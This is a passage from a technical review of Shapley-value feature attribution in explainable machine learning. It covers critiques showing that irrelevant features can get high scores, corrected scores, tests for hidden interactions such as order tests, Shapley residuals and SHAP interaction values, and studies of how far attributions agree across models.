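This limit matters for one of their own examples, a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials by Liu and colleagues. That study interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that the rules "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of patients' survival. A trial either applies a rule or does not, so the theorem does not cover this case. XOR shows that a Shapley value near zero does not in general imply no effect, but it does not show that the study was wrong about those rules.

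### Irrelevant features with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues on logical grounds that Shapley values can rank a feature that is provably irrelevant to a prediction above one that is relevant.

Relevance can be defined using sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their input values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Logicians who study machine learning call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise.

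*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) connects this definition to adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change the predicted class. If an adversarial example alters an irrelevant feature, some of its other alterations are enough to change the class. Minimal adversarial examples therefore alter only relevant features.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a classifier with four yes-or-no features. It returns 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it returns 0 at the input $(0,0,0,0)$.

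Fixing $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 0 guarantees this result, but if any one of them is free, the output can be 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$, and $x_1$ is irrelevant.

For the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang average absent features over all their possible combinations, which they treat as equally likely. The average outputs are:

| Other features fixed at 0 | $x_1$ absent | $x_1$ fixed at 0 | Contribution of $x_1$ |
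|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One of $x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two of them | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, $x_1$ is equally likely to come after none, one, two or all three of the other features, so its score is the average of the last column, $11/64 \approx 0.172$. The scores must sum to $0 - 3/16$, so the other three features each get an equal share of the remainder, about $-0.120$. The irrelevant feature, $x_1$, therefore has the largest score in absolute value.

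The dividends show how this happens. The main effect of $x_1$ is 3/16. Its interactions with one other feature sum to 3/16, its interactions with two others sum to $-3/16$, and the interaction of all four features is $-3/16$. These four terms add up to zero, which is why $x_1$ has no effect once the others are fixed. The Shapley value divides the terms by 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively before adding them, so they no longer cancel.

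In a classifier with yes-or-no features and outputs of 0 and 1, only interactions can cause this problem. If two features had separate, additive effects, their four combinations would produce at least three different outputs, but the classifier has only two. Without interactions, such a classifier can therefore depend on at most one feature, and every other feature scores zero.

### How common and how serious

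Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, at all 16 inputs each. In 61.7 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. The problem is less frequent for single predictions, because a function is counted even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. It occurs in about 10 per cent of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input. In about 0.16 per cent of the combinations, an irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, as in the worked example. These percentages are also a poor guide to trained models, most of which have more regular structure than the full set of possible functions.

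Checking the signs of the scores can prevent some mistakes, but not all. In the example, the score of $x_1$ is positive and the prediction is 0, so a careful reader would not cite $x_1$ as a reason for the 0. But Marques-Silva and Huang found that an irrelevant feature can also outscore a relevant one of the same sign. This happened in 11.7 per cent of the functions, though in only about 1 per cent of the combinations of function and input.

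A better defence is that the score and the logical test measure different things. Learning that $x_1 = 0$ doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, because that value lets the other features affect the output. This effect is real, and the Shapley value includes it. The logical test checks only what is needed to guarantee the prediction at this input.

The critics are right that the score does not answer the second question, and that a user who asks why the model returned 0 probably means the second question. Their stronger claim, that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed", follows only if the scores are supposed to measure relevance in the critics' sense.

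### Several classes and numerical outputs

The critique has been easier to dispute for classifiers with more than two classes. In the 2026 conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva compares two decision trees that differ only in the names of two classes, which are 4 and 7 in the first tree and 2 and 3 in the second. In both trees, $x_1$ alone decides whether the prediction is class 1. Yet for the same input, the score of $x_1$ is 0 in the first tree and 0.278 in the second.

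The scores change because the calculation averages class names as if they were quantities. Practitioners usually avoid this by explaining the probability or raw score of one class, so the example is mostly an objection to a bad choice of output.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, acknowledge that critics could call such examples artificial, and extend the argument to regression, where the outputs are real quantities. Their simplest model has two yes-or-no features and an adjustable number $\alpha$, which can be anything except zero:

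| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1 - 6\alpha$ |
| 0 | 1 | $1 + 2\alpha$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $(1,1)$, fixing $x_1$ guarantees an output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, and their interaction is $-2\alpha$. Each feature receives half the interaction, so $x_1$ scores $\alpha - \alpha = 0$ even though it determines the output, while $x_2$ scores $2\alpha - \alpha = \alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large. The same cancellation occurs in the admissions and office examples.

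Létoffé and colleagues then construct models with continuous features and the same average outputs, and so the same scores. One is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. They also sketch how to smooth it to have any desired number of derivatives. For regression, "the same prediction" means an output within a chosen tolerance, but the tolerance hardly matters here because fixing $x_1$ at 1 keeps the output at exactly 1. Making a model smoother does not prevent the failure, since smooth models can contain interactions of any size.

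### Corrected scores

The same group thinks the fault lies in the value function, not the Shapley formula, and has proposed replacements for that function since 2024. The first, which *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes as a workaround, is the probability that the predicted class stays the same when the features in $S$ are fixed. This probability does not depend on the names of the classes.

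This does not help with two classes, because the probability of keeping the prediction is either the average output or 1 minus that average, so the scores at most change sign. In the four-feature example, $x_1$ would score $-0.172$ and still rank first by absolute value.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) goes further by basing the value function on sufficient sets. In its simplest form, $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature gets a score of zero because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. A relevant feature gets a positive score because adding it makes at least one insufficient set sufficient and never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In the four-feature example, the corrected scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for each of the others.

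The correction prevents cancellation, but an additive score still cannot represent how the features combine. One example in Marques-Silva's talk uses seven data points instead of a complete model. Among these points, fixing $x_1$ guarantees the prediction at $(1,1,1,1)$, and so does fixing both $x_2$ and $x_4$. The corrected scores are 2/3 for $x_1$, 1/6 each for $x_2$ and $x_4$, and 0 for $x_3$. The scores would be the same if the prediction required $x_1$ together with either $x_2$ or $x_4$, so they don't show whether $x_1$ is enough by itself. XOR and the product also both get corrected scores of 1/2 for each feature at $(1,1)$.

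Corrected scores are also hard to compute. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm for them is known. The group's tool, nuSHAP, can test sufficiency quickly by using a sample of data points, but the guarantee then covers only that sample.

A small sample can also make too many sets sufficient. If no other point in the sample matches the input exactly on any feature, every feature is sufficient alone and all $d$ features score $1/d$. Sundararajan and Najmi described the same problem for conditional Shapley values. Marques-Silva notes that other comparisons, such as whether a value exceeds a threshold, can replace exact equality, but the scores then depend on the thresholds.

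*The Explanation Game* (2025) compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 50 predictions from each of several tabular datasets and found essentially no correlation, so one cannot replace the other. The comparison does not show which is better, because the two tools use different value functions and so measure different things.

### How people read the scores

Some of the misreadings come from researchers who promoted the methods. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that the Shapley axioms together guarantee that every influence of a feature on the prediction shows up in the scores (quoted by Marques-Silva and Huang). XOR is a counterexample if this is taken to mean that each score reveals its feature's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two studies that used SHAP or integrated gradients to choose which features to adjust to make outcomes fairer. That choice requires knowing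 what would happen if a feature changed.

Evidence about ordinary users is older and less specific. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to study how they use SHAP and a tool for additive models. Participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The study tested general understanding, so it does not establish how often people mistake a share of a joint effect for a feature's own effect. But users who cannot describe a plot of the scores seem unlikely to allow for interactions the plot does not show.

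### Uses that survive

An exact nonzero score proves that the model uses the feature somewhere if the score comes from a single baseline or the marginal value function. In both cases, a feature the model ignores never changes the output, so its score is zero. In the four-feature classifier, the score of 0.172 for $x_1$ therefore shows that the model depends on $x_1$ for some inputs. Conditional scores do not support this inference, because a feature the model ignores can get a nonzero score if it is correlated with one the model uses. Scores estimated by random sampling need a margin for error.

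In a model without interactions, the scores are exact effects. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions $f_j$, the marginal Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

If a model is additive, a feature's score is the expected drop in output when a random value from the background replaces the feature's value. With a single baseline, the score is the actual drop, and removing several features lowers the output by the sum of their scores. The zero score for $x_1$ in the curved function $f_A$ is right in this sense, because returning $x_1$ from 1 to 0 leaves the output unchanged. A user needs evidence other than the scores to believe that the model is additive, such as knowing that its designer built it that way.

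Dividing a total among features is valid for any model, as long as the people concerned accept the rules of division. For example, the firm that bought a foreign good can report the Shapley value of about 62 as the price's share of its extra spending, but not as the amount it would have saved if the price hadn't changed.

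## Tests that reveal a hidden interaction, and what they found in trained models

A Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all the orders in which features can be added. The simplest way to look for an interaction is therefore to add the features one at a time in several orders and compare each feature's contributions before averaging them. In an additive model, a feature contributes the same amount in every order, so if the amount changes, the feature takes part in an interaction.

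### The order test

*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) applies this test to Break Down, a method that adds features one at a time in a chosen order and reports each one's marginal contribution. For $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$, $x_1$ contributes 2 when added first and 6 when added second. The difference of 4 is the interaction.

Their main example is a random forest that predicts whether a passenger on the *Titanic* survived, from age, sex and ticket class. For a two-year-old boy in second class, it gives a survival probability of 0.964, about 56 percentage points above the average prediction. Two orders divide this rise as follows, in percentage points:

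| Order | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | $-19.0$ | $-6.6$ | $+81.2$ |
| Sex, age, class | $-19.0$ | $+48.0$ | $+26.6$ |

Travelling in second class slightly lowers the prediction for a male passenger of unknown age, but raises it by 48 points for a male passenger known to be two years old. These contributions differ by 54.6 points. The two contributions of age differ by the same amount, because both differences measure the interaction between age and class for a male passenger.

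The Shapley values are $+0.41$ for age, $+0.24$ for class and $-0.09$ for sex. They don't show that the effect of class can change sign. LIME gives $-0.16$, $-0.03$ and $+0.41$, the opposite sign for every feature. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions may cause such disagreements. However, LIME's signs would also be reversed if its coefficients described the probability of death, so the order test is better evidence of an interaction.

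Sex interacts with the other features too. Its contribution is $-19$ points when it is added first, but its average over all orders is only $-9$. When Gosiewska and Biecek treat age and class as a unit and add them first, the pair contributes $+53.5$ points, and sex then adds only about $+2$. Being male lowers the prediction substantially when no other features have been added, but barely changes it for a small child in second class.

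With many features there are too many orders to try them all, so Gosiewska and Biecek sample orders at random and plot the spread of each feature's contributions. They call this spread uncertainty, which is a little misleading because it comes from the model, not from estimation error. Sampling more orders gives a more precise estimate of the spread but does not reduce it.

### A benchmark of 5,600 explanations

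Gosiewska and Biecek also have a faster method, iBreakDown. It computes the main effect of every feature and the interaction of every pair, then sorts them by absolute size. It goes down the list and adds each feature or pair to the explanation, skipping any that includes a feature already added. A pair can therefore appear only if its interaction is at least as large in absolute size as the main effect of each of its features.

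They ran it on 28 datasets with two classes each. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and three boosted tree models, with trees of depth 1, 2 and 3, and explained 50 predictions from each model. They report that about 71 per cent of the 5,600 explanations contained interactions. Their own detailed results give a much lower figure of 2,036 explanations, or 36 per cent:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction, out of 1,400 | Share |
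|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

The depth-1 models are a problem for the method because it reports interactions where there should be none. A tree of depth 1 splits on a single feature, so a sum of such trees is additive and should have no interactions. Yet on three datasets (spam, electricity prices and bank marketing), all 50 explanations of the depth-1 model contained at least one interaction.

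Gosiewska and Biecek blame correlations in the data. Correlation does create interactions under a conditional value function, which their definitions use. But their algorithm appears to replace every value in a column with the input's value and average the outputs. That is the marginal value function, under which every interaction in an additive function is exactly zero, regardless of correlations.

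A more likely cause is the output scale. Boosted classifiers add up their trees in log-odds, and converting the sum to a probability can create interactions. iBreakDown would report an interaction for the classifier with log-odds of $-4 + 3x_1 + 3x_2$, because its interaction in probability, 0.36, is larger than its main effects of 0.25. The *Titanic* example uses probabilities, and if the benchmark did too, some of its interactions come from this conversion.

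The scale may not explain everything. On the spam data, every explanation of the depth-1 model had at least four interactions, while the depth-2 model had none in 50 explanations. Rounding error could contribute, because features that a model ignores have main effects and interactions of zero, and tiny errors then decide their order in the sorted list.

The method can also miss real interactions. It reports none for $5x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ because 3 is smaller than both main effects, even though the interaction contributes a quarter of the output. The 36 per cent figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often interactions matter.

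The clearest result comes from the monks-problems-2 dataset, where models that could represent interactions were also more accurate. The method found interactions in none of the 50 explanations for the depth-1 model, 18 of the 50 for the depth-2 model, and all 50 for both the depth-3 model and the random forest.

### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues developed a measure that covers all orders at once. The Shapley residual of feature $i$ takes four steps to compute:

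1. Draw a point for every set of features, and connect two points if the sets differ by one feature. With three features, this gives a cube with 8 corners and 12 edges.
2. On each edge that adds feature $i$, write the feature's marginal contribution. On all other edges, write 0.
3. Find the value function whose changes along the edges come closest to these numbers, in the least-squares sense.
4. Subtract those changes from the numbers in step 2. The remainder on each edge is the residual.

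If feature $i$ always contributes the same amount, an additive value function fits exactly and the residual is zero. If its contributions vary, no value function fits exactly, because a value function's changes must add up to the same total along any two routes between the same sets, and the numbers from step 2 don't.

For $x_1$ in $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the calculation is:

| Edge | Number from step 2 | Closest fit | Residual |
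|---|---|---|---|
| Add $x_1$ first | 2 | 3 | $-1$ |
| Add $x_1$ after $x_2$ | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Add $x_2$ first | 0 | $-1$ | 1 |
| Add $x_2$ after $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | $-1$ |

Both routes through the fitted column end at 4, since $3 + 1 = -1 + 5 = 4$. This is the Shapley value of $x_1$. Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst proved that the fit always ends at the Shapley value, so the residual is the part of the feature's contributions that the score leaves out.

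Kumar and colleagues reduce the residual to a single number by dividing its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the length of the original list. For $x_1$ this ratio is $2/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.32$. For either feature of XOR at $(1,1)$, it is about 0.71, the highest value possible with two features. The ratio reaches this maximum exactly when a feature's two contributions cancel and its score is zero, which is when the score is most misleading.

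Residuals can also show which features interact. In $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the residual of $x_1$ is zero, but those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are not. The residual of a set is the sum of its members' residuals. Those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal and opposite, so the set $\{x_2, x_3\}$ has a residual of zero, which means that the two features interact only with each other.

High residuals showed that the near-zero scores for light in the office example concealed interactions. Kumar and colleagues also trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. The scores for sex were close to zero for both men and women, which suggests that sex hardly mattered. The residuals were low for nearly all men, but among women they were low almost only for those married to a civilian spouse who was present. For many other women, the score for sex therefore concealed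 interactions. Marital status is the likely partner, but a single feature's residual does not identify which features it interacts with. The joint residual of sex and marital status would test this, but the experiments cover only single features.

In a seven-feature mortality model, the residuals for blood pressure were high among middle-aged people at every reading. This suggests that the effect of blood pressure at those ages depends on other features.

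The main drawback is that computing an exact residual requires the value of every set of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. With 30 features, there are more than a billion sets. Kumar and colleagues also say that researchers still need to test whether residuals help people make better decisions.

### SHAP interaction values

A residual warns of an interaction without measuring its effect on the prediction. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, instead extend the list of scores to a table with an entry for every pair. With $I_{ij}(T)$ again standing for the interaction between $i$ and $j$ when the features in $T$ are already present, the entry for a pair is

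$$\Phi_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{2\,(d-1)!}\, I_{ij}(T).$$

This is half the pair's average interaction, because the table lists each pair twice, as $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. Whatever remains of a feature's Shapley value goes on the diagonal as its main effect:

$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \Phi_{ij}.$$

For $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the interaction is 4, so each off-diagonal entry is 2. The Shapley values are 4 and 3, which leaves main effects of 2 and 1. The table for this model is on the left, and the one for XOR is on the right:

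$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row sums to its feature's Shapley value. The rows for XOR sum to zero, but the individual entries show the effects that cancel. The additive model $4x_1 + 3x_2$, which has the same scores as the model on the left, would have 4 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide an effect of this kind. Participants saw a decision tree in which a patient's risk of a disease is 80 with both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. The average risk is 20, so a patient with both symptoms is 60 above average. The most common answer was 30 for each symptom, which matches the Shapley values. But the question gave participants no place to enter a value for the pair. In the table of interaction values, each symptom has a main effect of 20 and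 the interaction accounts for the other 20.

For tree models, computing the table takes fairly little time. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm explains a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Computing the interaction values means running it about twice for every feature, once with that feature present and once with it absent.

### Three-way parity

If no more than two features interact at once, the table fully accounts for the dividends. A three-way interaction brings back the problem that affected single scores.

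Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* with three-way parity, which returns 1 if an odd number of features are on. They average absent features over a uniform background. If any feature is absent, the average output is 1/2, whatever the values of the others. With all three features present at $(1,1,1)$, the output is 1. All main effects and pair interactions are therefore zero, and the trio has a dividend of 1/2. At inputs with an output of 0, the dividend is $-1/2$ and all the scores below change sign.

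The Shapley value gives each feature a third of the dividend, or 1/6. What a pair receives depends on the index:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | The trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/6 | no entry | no entry |
| SHAP interaction values, both entries added | $-1/12$ | 1/4 | no entry |
| Shapley-Taylor index, up to pairs | 0 | 1/6 | no entry |
| Faith-Shap index, up to pairs | $-1/12$ | 1/4 | no entry |

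Every row accounts for the full change of 1/2, but only the dividends describe the model correctly. The SHAP interaction values show three positive pair interactions and three negative main effects, although no single feature or pair has any effect in parity. A model with no three-way interaction would have the same SHAP interaction values if its output changed by $-1/12$ for each feature present and by $1/4$ for each pair present.

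Aghilar and colleagues conclude that some indices, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair a score of zero, and that others give $\pm 1/4$. The zeros are correct only if the index goes up to three features and so has an entry for the trio. If an index stops at pairs and satisfies completeness, it has to distribute the 1/2 among its entries, which is why the pairs get 1/6 or 1/4 in the table. The theorem is therefore a reason to include higher orders. It does not rule out numerical interaction scores in general, and Aghilar and colleagues say that it isn't a universal impossibility result. But higher orders take more computation, because 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios.

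Of the other tests, iBreakDown misses parity because it computes only main effects and pair interactions. Shapley residuals detect it, with a ratio of about 0.65 for each feature. The order test also detects it, because each feature contributes 1/2 when it comes last and nothing otherwise. But Gosiewska and Biecek measure the spread in this test by the interquartile range, which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the contributions. In parity on five or more features, a feature comes last in at most a fifth of the orders, so its interquartile range is zero. The full range would still reveal the interaction if the sample included an order in which the feature came last.

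### Separate scores for unique, redundant and synergistic effects

Aghilar and colleagues propose replacing each feature's score with three numbers. They start from the model's error and not its output. Let $L(C)$ be the average error when only the features in $C$ are present, and let the gain from feature $i$ be the fall in error when it joins $C$:

$$G_i(C) = L(C) - L(C \cup \{i\}).$$

The unique effect is the smallest gain over all sets $C$. The redundant effect is the feature's gain alone minus the smallest gain, and the synergistic effect is the largest gain minus the feature's gain alone. The three effects sum to the largest gain.

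In three-way parity, a feature reduces the error only when the other two are present, and then by 1/2. Its unique and redundant effects are therefore zero and its synergistic effect is 1/2. The method also separates some models that have identical Shapley values. All three models below return 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at a baseline of $(0,0)$, with Shapley values of 1/2 each. If the correct answer is 1 and the error is the squared difference from it, each feature's effects are:

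| Model | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

The results for the product and the maximum are as expected. The last row shows that the measure can mislead, because the model only adds its features and yet half of the error counts as redundant. Adding one feature cuts the squared error from 1 to 1/4, which leaves only 1/4 for the other to remove. Measuring error changes the output scale, which can create interactions just as converting log-odds to probabilities can.

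The three numbers also don't show how many features interact. With a uniform background, each feature has the same profile in two-way XOR as in three-way parity. Aghilar and colleagues also score pairs of features, which helps identify a feature's partners.

They tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model, and treated ten of its attention heads as the features. Attention heads are components that move information between words. The model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. With only ten heads, they could run all 1,024 combinations, replacing each absent head's activity with its average.

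Head 10.0 shows why testing one component at a time can mislead. When it was the only one of the ten heads present, it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.24. In its most favourable combination with other heads, it increased that preference by 0.78. Researchers who restored heads individually would have concluded that it was slightly harmful. Two other heads had almost no effect alone but a clear synergistic effect.

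This is good evidence of interactions inside a trained network, because the test covered every combination of the chosen heads. Larger problems require sampling, which can miss the sets with the smallest and largest gains, so the unique effect tends to look too large. Aghilar and colleagues faced this in an experiment on chest X-rays divided into 196 patches.

### Scoring groups of features

Another option is to score each interacting group as a whole instead of dividing the interaction among its features. These scores can reproduce a model's output exactly if groups can overlap, but a user first has to find the groups.

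Sivill and Flach search for non-overlapping groups automatically. They take one feature and test it against all the remaining features together by checking whether

$$\bigl|v(A \cup B) - v(A) - v(B)\bigr| > \epsilon,$$

where $A$ is the current group, $B$ is the rest, and $v(\emptyset)$ is zero. If the difference exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, they split $B$ in half and test each half, and continue until they reach single features. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to $d \log d$, far more slowly than the number of sets.

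Interactions can also cancel when many features are tested at once. In Fried's example, $(z_1 - z_4)(z_2 - z_3)$, feature 1 interacts with features 2 and 3, but the test finds no interaction because the value is zero for feature 1 alone, for the other three together and for all four. Sivill and Flach run their tests on randomly chosen inputs, which makes an exact cancellation unlikely if the features are continuous.

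On three artificial functions of seven features, they recovered the groups perfectly and reported an error of zero, compared with average errors of 0.34 to 1.14 for Shapley values. This comparison is less informative than it looks because they defined the correct answer as each group's joint score, which Shapley values are not designed to estimate.

The threshold is a practical weakness. With a conditional value function, the groups varied widely at the usual threshold because it is hard to say how much correlation should count as an interaction. Comparing the groups under marginal and conditional value functions can still show whether an interaction comes from the model or the data. If $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$ in $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the marginal value function separates $x_1$ from the other two features, while the conditional one groups all three together.

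Groups can also come from knowledge of the subject. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a credit model with two features for late payments and one for income:

$$f = \sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3).$$

Here $x_1$ counts payments up to three months late, $x_2$ counts those more than three months late, and $x_3$ is income. At $(0, 40, 20)$ with a baseline of zeros, either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone brings the output close to 1. The Shapley values are therefore about 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so the two late-payment features together get about 1/2.

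Suppose the bank instead records the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Both are now 40, and each of the three features alone is enough to bring the output close to 1. Each feature's Shapley value becomes 1/3, so late payments get 2/3 in total, although the applicant, the information and the prediction are the same. If the two late-payment features count as one player from the start, the group gets 1/2 under both ways of recording them.

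Grouping makes the score for late payments independent of how the bank records them, but interactions between groups remain. Late payments and income each raise the output by almost 1 alone, but together they raise it by only about 1, so their interaction is about $-1$. The group scores of 1/2 each do not show this interaction, and scores for single features would not either.

Instead of scoring each feature, an explanation can name a set of features that is sufficient to keep the prediction the same while the others vary within a chosen range. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to find the smallest such set in networks that add up separate components, each depending on one or a few features. If every component depends on a single feature, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. But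 if components can depend on several features, even a small fixed number, the worst case requires exponentially many checks under standard assumptions.

The paper's example shows why interactions make the search harder. A model adds two components, one that depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and one that depends on $x_2$ and $x_3$. With $x_1$ and $x_3$ fixed at 1, changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the first component from $-2$ to 3 and lowers the second from 3 to $-2$. The output is 1 in both cases, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ are sufficient to determine it. Someone who checked each component separately would have to allow for both being $-2$ at once, and so could not confirm that $x_1$ and $x_3$ are sufficient.

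Refaeli and colleagues make the problem manageable by accepting this more cautious check or by requiring that the components overlap little. The resulting sets are guaranteed to be sufficient, but they do not show how their members combine.

### Accurate models with different attributions

If interactions affect attributions in practice, a model that can represent them should often have different attributions from one that cannot. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares SHAP values across four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds, on 24 datasets. It includes only cases where all five models predicted the same class, about 68 per cent of the test data.

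The study measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the features, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Agreement was below 0.5 in 35 per cent of all comparisons.

These differences can affect how people judge a model. For 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost, a boosted tree model, and the logistic regression predicted the same income class. XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while the logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. A fairness audit of only the top three features would flag sex in the logistic regression but not in XGBoost.

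Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can represent and linear models cannot. The evidence for this is weak. Two models that predict the same class may still give very different probabilities. The study reports measuring how many interactions the datasets contain, but does not establish how large a gap interactions of a given strength should cause. Trees can also represent curves, which linear models cannot. If the outcome depends on $x_1^2 + x_2$ and $x_1$ is spread evenly around zero, there is no interaction, but a linear model gives $x_1$ a weight near zero and a tree model does not. This example contradicts the study's theorem that the gap disappears whenever there are no interactions.

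Another experiment used the same training data for every model. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average agreement of 0.37, while two XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly. But with its default settings, XGBoost does not sample rows or features at random, so changing the seed normally produces the same model. The perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence of how much two different tree models would agree.

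The study's results for neural networks suggest that interactions are not the main cause. Average agreement was 0.51 between neural networks and trees and 0.53 between linear models and trees. If interactions were the main cause, the first number should be higher than the second, because neural networks and trees can both represent interactions.

Thackshanaramana also suggests judging an explanation's reliability by the average agreement among several models. When four models agreed closely, a fifth agreed with them 89 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the four disagreed. Such agreement may help to predict whether another model would have similar scores, but it does not test for interactions. Models that have all learned XOR divide its interaction in the same way, so their scores can agree perfectly and still conceal it.

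Comparing boosted trees of depth 1 with deeper ones would better isolate the effect of interactions. Both can fit curves, but only the deeper trees can represent interactions on the log-odds scale. Gosiewska and Biecek trained such models on all 28 of their datasets, but counted the interactions in each explanation and did not measure how much the models' scores differed.
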